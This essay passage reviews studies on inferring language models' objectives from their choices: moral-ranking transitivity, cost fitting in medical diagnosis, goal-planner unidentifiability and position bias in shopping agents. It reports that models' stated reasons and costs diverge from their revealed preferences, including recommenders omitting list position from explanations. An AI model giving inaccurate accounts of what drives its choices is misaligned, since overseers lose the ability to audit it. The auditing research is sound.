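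Few real shoppers are perfectly consistent, so Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which scores how close a set of purchases comes to consistency. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) uses this index. The analyst counts a basket as rejected only if it cost no more than a share e of what the agent spent, and lowers e from 1 until the contradictions disappear. The score is the value of e where this happens, which is 0.8 here because the rejected baskets cost 80% of the budget. A score of 1 normally means full consistency, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that it can also occur when the axiom fails, if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one.

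How demanding the test is depends on the budgets. If one budget can buy everything the other can and more, an agent that spends all its money cannot contradict itself. Applying the test to language models requires treating a prompt as a budget. The *Survey* warns that the results depend on the prompt, the model version and the subject.

### Testing language models for a fixed ranking

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether the choices of five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4) were transitive. They described two moral violations at a time, such as causing physical harm and betraying a group, and asked which was worse. Each set of choices compared seven kinds of violation at one of six levels of severity and in one of two orders of presentation, which gave 12 sets per model and 60 in total.

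| What the choices had to fit | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least 50% of the time in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings, with one drawn at random for each choice | 13 of 60 |

The mixture allows several rankings but still constrains the model's choices. If X comes above Y in 90% of a model's rankings, and Y above Z in 90%, then X must come above Z in at least 80%. A model that fits this pattern for the first two pairs but picks X over Z only 60% of the time would pass the first test but fail the third. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model and accounted for six of the eight sets that passed the second test.

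Swapping which violation came first changed the ranking, or left no clear ranking, in 26 of 30 cases. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to have a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the separate rankings. Shuffling the options and averaging the answers, as many audits do, measures an attribute's average effect well, but it can also make a model appear to have a single objective.

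The researchers read each answer from the probabilities the model gave to possible first words, with reasoning switched off. Models that reason before answering may be more consistent. Answers may also be less stable for moral dilemmas than for a choice between two staplers.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in pairs on each of four tasks. Two tasks had correct answers: which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. The other two asked which joke is funnier and whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all combinations of model and task, a single ranking with independent random noise could not explain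 the choices. The inconsistencies remained when the researchers compared only answers to the same wording and order.

A mixture of consistent rankings can produce such cycles. Suppose a model uses each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time. It then picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of up to five rankings. The mixtures usually predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

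Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may hold several systems of values, learned from the many people who wrote its training data. Their results on city sizes are a reason for caution, because whether Denver is larger than Boston doesn't depend on anyone's values. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices still placed Denver third of 50 cities, while the main one placed it 41st. They attribute such cases to persistent confusion about particular items, and acknowledge that the choices themselves are the only evidence that the separate rankings exist.

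The two studies are compatible, since a mixture of rankings can predict better than one ranking and still fail an exact test. Not every model is inconsistent on every subject, as a single ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices on the car dilemmas.

### Making a model's choices consistent

A designer who needs consistent choices can impose them. Karnysheva and colleagues extracted a choice function from language models, a rule that specifies which options to choose from any set. They applied it to a car assistant that reminds the driver to bring useful objects. In rain, a driver might be equally happy with an umbrella or a raincoat, prefer either to a jacket, and prefer all three to a laptop. An assistant that always ranks the raincoat first would recommend it over an equally good umbrella.

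Researchers asked GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, all long superseded, to compare 40 objects in pairs for each of 23 situations. They asked about every pair in both orders and treated contradictory answers as a tie. One method ranked the objects by total score, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Another put all the objects that formed a cycle into one tied group. The table compares the results for GPT-4 with the preferences of a model user.

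| Method | User's strict preferences respected | Distance from all the user's preferences, including ties |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 80% | – |
| Points | 85% | 241.5 |
| Merging cycles | 14% | 170.7 |

The distance, where lower is better, adds one for each pair in the wrong order and half for each pair tied in only the user's ranking or only the model's. The points method is best on the first measure, and merging cycles is best on the second.

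The second measure is flawed, though, because it can give a good score to a nearly useless assistant. With Llama 2, merging cycles left almost all 40 objects in a single tied group, but the distance was 176.9, close to the best result of any model (167.4).

Both methods impose a consistent ranking on the model's inconsistent answers rather than uncovering one it already had, and the two rankings differ. An auditor who used both methods could report two different objectives for the same model.

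### Inferring the costs behind medical decisions

Most real decisions involve uncertainty, which makes an objective harder to infer. A model may diagnose a disease because it assigns the disease a high probability, or because it gives great weight to avoiding a missed case. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* by asking the model for the probability of disease as well as its decision.

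The researchers used four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants. The first two drew on hospital records and a US health survey, and the others on statistical models that clinicians had specified. They tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each patient, they asked the model for the probability of the condition in one conversation and for a decision in another. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

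If p is the probability that the patient has the condition, each decision has an expected cost:

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Diagnose | (1 − p) × cost of a false positive |
| Rule out | p × cost of a missed case |
| Defer | Cost of deferring |

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false positive, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for a deferral. Diagnosing then has the lowest expected penalty when the probability of the condition is above 50%, ruling out has the lowest when it is below 12.5%, and deferring has the lowest in between. The researchers worked backwards from the probabilities and decisions, using a conditional logit to find the penalties that made those decisions most likely. As with other logit weights, only the ratios between the penalties are meaningful.

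#### Were the decisions consistent?

Yamin and colleagues calculated the lowest-cost decision for each patient under the fitted costs and counted how often the model had chosen it. They repeated this with a decision prompt that included the probability the model had given in the first conversation. They also asked each model to state the relative costs and checked whether its decisions matched them.

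| Model | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, own probability in the prompt | Costs the model stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 41.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 54.8% |

The first column suggests that the decisions were fairly consistent with a single set of costs for each task. But a model that nearly always makes the same decision can easily get a high score. In some settings the models almost always deferred, and a very low cost of deferring explains those decisions well, whatever else the models take into account.

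The prompt also did not present deferring as an option with a cost. The researchers asked whether the model could make a decision and counted "No" as a deferral, so the low fitted cost of deferring may partly reflect how the models understood the question.

The second column is the best evidence of goal-directed choice, since GPT-5's decisions at high reasoning effort matched the fitted costs in every case. However, including the model's own probability estimate in the prompt also raised the fitted cost of deferring. A decision-maker with fixed costs would not change its decisions when given its own estimate. Apparently, these models either did not fully use the estimate until the prompt included it, or weighed the outcomes differently once it did.

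Small errors in the stated probabilities do not seem to affect the fitted costs much. Adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by no more than 2.5%.

#### Could the models describe their objectives?

The stated costs explained the decisions poorly, and the models tended to exaggerate how much worse a missed case was than a false positive. Asking again with a particular patient's details did not consistently improve the match, which rose to 60.4% for Llama but fell to 32.4% for DeepSeek.

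The comparison may understate the models' self-knowledge for two reasons. The fitted costs have an automatic advantage over the stated costs because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they then scored. More importantly, the researchers asked the models what the relative costs "should be" in a clinical support system, not which costs they had used. A person might also give an ideal answer and decide differently in practice. The results still show that an auditor cannot use stated costs in place of evidence from decisions.

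#### Did instructions change the objective?

The researchers next specified the costs in the prompt and fitted them again from the new decisions. The fitted cost ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort was the most likely to come close to the target, but at minimal effort it tended to fall short. Llama tended to overshoot, and DeepSeek was the most likely to move in the wrong direction.

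Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the fitted costs could predict how much an instruction would help. They simulated a decision-maker that kept the model's probabilities but adopted the specified costs exactly. The predicted benefits correlated with the actual ones at 0.56. Using the costs that the model appeared to follow after the instruction raised this to 0.91, partly because the researchers had estimated those costs from the same decisions they were predicting.

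Predictions failed when the prompt supplied the true probability of disease. The simulation should have worked again if this had corrected the model's beliefs without changing its costs, but the correlation was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 only when the researchers also allowed the costs to change. Separate beliefs and costs described each set of decisions reasonably well, but changing one also changed the other.

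Training can make smaller models more coherent. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave models with up to 12 billion parameters the cost of each kind of error and asked whether to act. In one example, supporting a student unnecessarily costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the model should act if the probability of a dropout is at least 100 / 1,100, or 9.1%. Before training, the models often made decisions that were inconsistent with the probabilities they had stated, and they changed those probabilities when the prompt included the costs. Training on examples of the correct calculation reduced both problems, including on subjects and wordings not used in training.

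### The same behaviour, many goals

Perfectly consistent choices would still leave a deeper ambiguity, because behaviour results from a goal together with a way of pursuing it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the second part a planner. They write R for the goal, p for the planner and π for the resulting behaviour:

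p(R) = π

An observer sees only the behaviour π and has to infer both the planner p and the goal R. If the planner is perfectly competent, the behaviour rules out many possible goals. If nothing is known about the planner, any goal fits any behaviour, because the planner might produce the same actions whatever the goal.

Consider a booking site that always lists the cheapest hotel first. At least four pairs fit this behaviour equally well:

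| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| List cheap hotels first | Does what best serves the goal |
| List expensive hotels first | Does what serves the goal worst |
| None | Follows a fixed rule |
| Do exactly what the site does | Does what best serves the goal |

The second pair reverses both parts of the first, so the reversals cancel out. Most people would reject the last three explanations as contrived and choose the first because it is simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not justify this choice.

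They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the goal reproduces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The contrived pairs come close to this minimum. The third consists of the behaviour and an empty goal, and the fourth turns the behaviour into a goal by giving 1 point for each action the site takes and 0 for any other. The second reverses both parts of the first, which adds only two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the first.

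An explanation that people would find reasonable is often longer, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what a shopper wants would have to separate the size of that error from the shopper's real taste for each product, which requires information that the behaviour alone does not contain.

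Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the contrived and reversed pairs, assuming that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Their arguments that reasonable explanations are longer are only informal, and they concern people. A site that sorts hotels by a short formula may well have a reasonable explanation as short as the contrived ones. Simplicity would then not rule out the right pair, but it still could not distinguish that pair from its reverse.

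Competent behaviour does not always reveal a single goal. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied methods that infer a reward function (a numerical goal) from data. Several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data, and which ones fit depends on the type of data, such as demonstrations or comparisons. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as a constant added to every utility, but it becomes a problem if different actions are best under the remaining functions in a situation the auditor cares about.

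### Is a preference for first place a goal or a mistake?

The position effect is a practical case of this ambiguity. If an agent favours whichever hotel comes first in a shuffled list, at least three explanations predict the same choices:

| Explanation | Goal | How the agent pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the objective | A good hotel, preferably the one listed first | Accurately |
| Error | A good hotel | Overrates whichever hotel comes first |
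| Inference | A good hotel | Treats first place as evidence of quality |

Telling the agent that the order is random would test the third explanation. The closest test in the ACES mock store was the instruction to ignore position. Most of the effect remained, which suggests that inference does not fully explain it.

Records of choices cannot distinguish the first two explanations if both give first place the same advantage. Calling the effect an error depends on a judgement about what the agent is for. Someone who asks for a good mousepad is presumably not asking for whichever one is in the top row, so it is reasonable to treat the preference as an error. If a platform had trained the agent to favour a place it sells to advertisers, the agent would be working as intended when it made the same purchases.

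The distinction affects the remedy. Showing the agent several shuffled lists and combining its answers would reduce an unintended position effect. A platform that profits from the effect would have little reason to do this, so a regulator would also need to address the incentive.

### Ways around the problem

One response is to add assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann do not consider the problem hopeless, and point out that people routinely agree about each other's goals and mistakes. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions because observation alone cannot supply them. Auditors make such assumptions too, for example when they treat unexplained choices as noise. An auditor of a commercial site can also assume that the company wants revenue and employs competent engineers. These assumptions make it implausible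 that Trivago was trying to lose money and failing, but they do not show whether a particular weight was deliberate.

Auditors can also observe the system in more varied situations, which can remove much of the ambiguity if the system is known to act optimally. This does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because they already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. But auditors usually have to choose only between a few plausible explanations, and a well-chosen test can distinguish them. Shuffling the list is one such test, although it cannot exclude a planner that does the opposite of what its goal requires.

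A third response is to ask the company or the model what the goal is. Companies' statements and internal documents can help, but a language model's description of itself is another output that needs explaining. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) distinguish the general principles a model reports from the preferences its decisions reveal in particular situations, and the two can differ. Similarly, the reasons the models gave for recommending hotels left out list position even where it affected their choices.

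Looking inside a system gives different evidence about its objective than watching its behaviour does. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. The call is the same in both cases, but her decision procedure may differ. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is high, she is probably after the money. If it judges Bob's hand from his behaviour and calls when she is likely to lose, she probably wants to flatter him. This inference works only if the variables in the procedure mean what their names suggest.

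Researchers have begun to look for comparable evidence in language models. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a pattern in the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B that predicts which of two tasks the model will choose and tracks its preferences as they change across prompts. But the researchers found the pattern by training a statistical model to predict choices, so the pattern alone does not show whether a preference is a goal or a systematic error.

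Predictions alone are arguably enough for some audits, but not for every legal question. A hotel deciding whether to cut its price needs to know how the agent will respond, and all four explanations for the booking site predict the same response. The Australian court likewise penalised Trivago without deciding what its engineers had intended. The US case against Amazon, however, depends partly on what the company knew.

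Predictions from fitted weights can also fail when conditions change. The costs that Yamin and colleagues inferred predicted the benefit of specifying new costs fairly well, but did not predict the benefit of supplying better probabilities. An auditor who wants only predictions therefore has to test them separately for each kind of change they are meant to cover.
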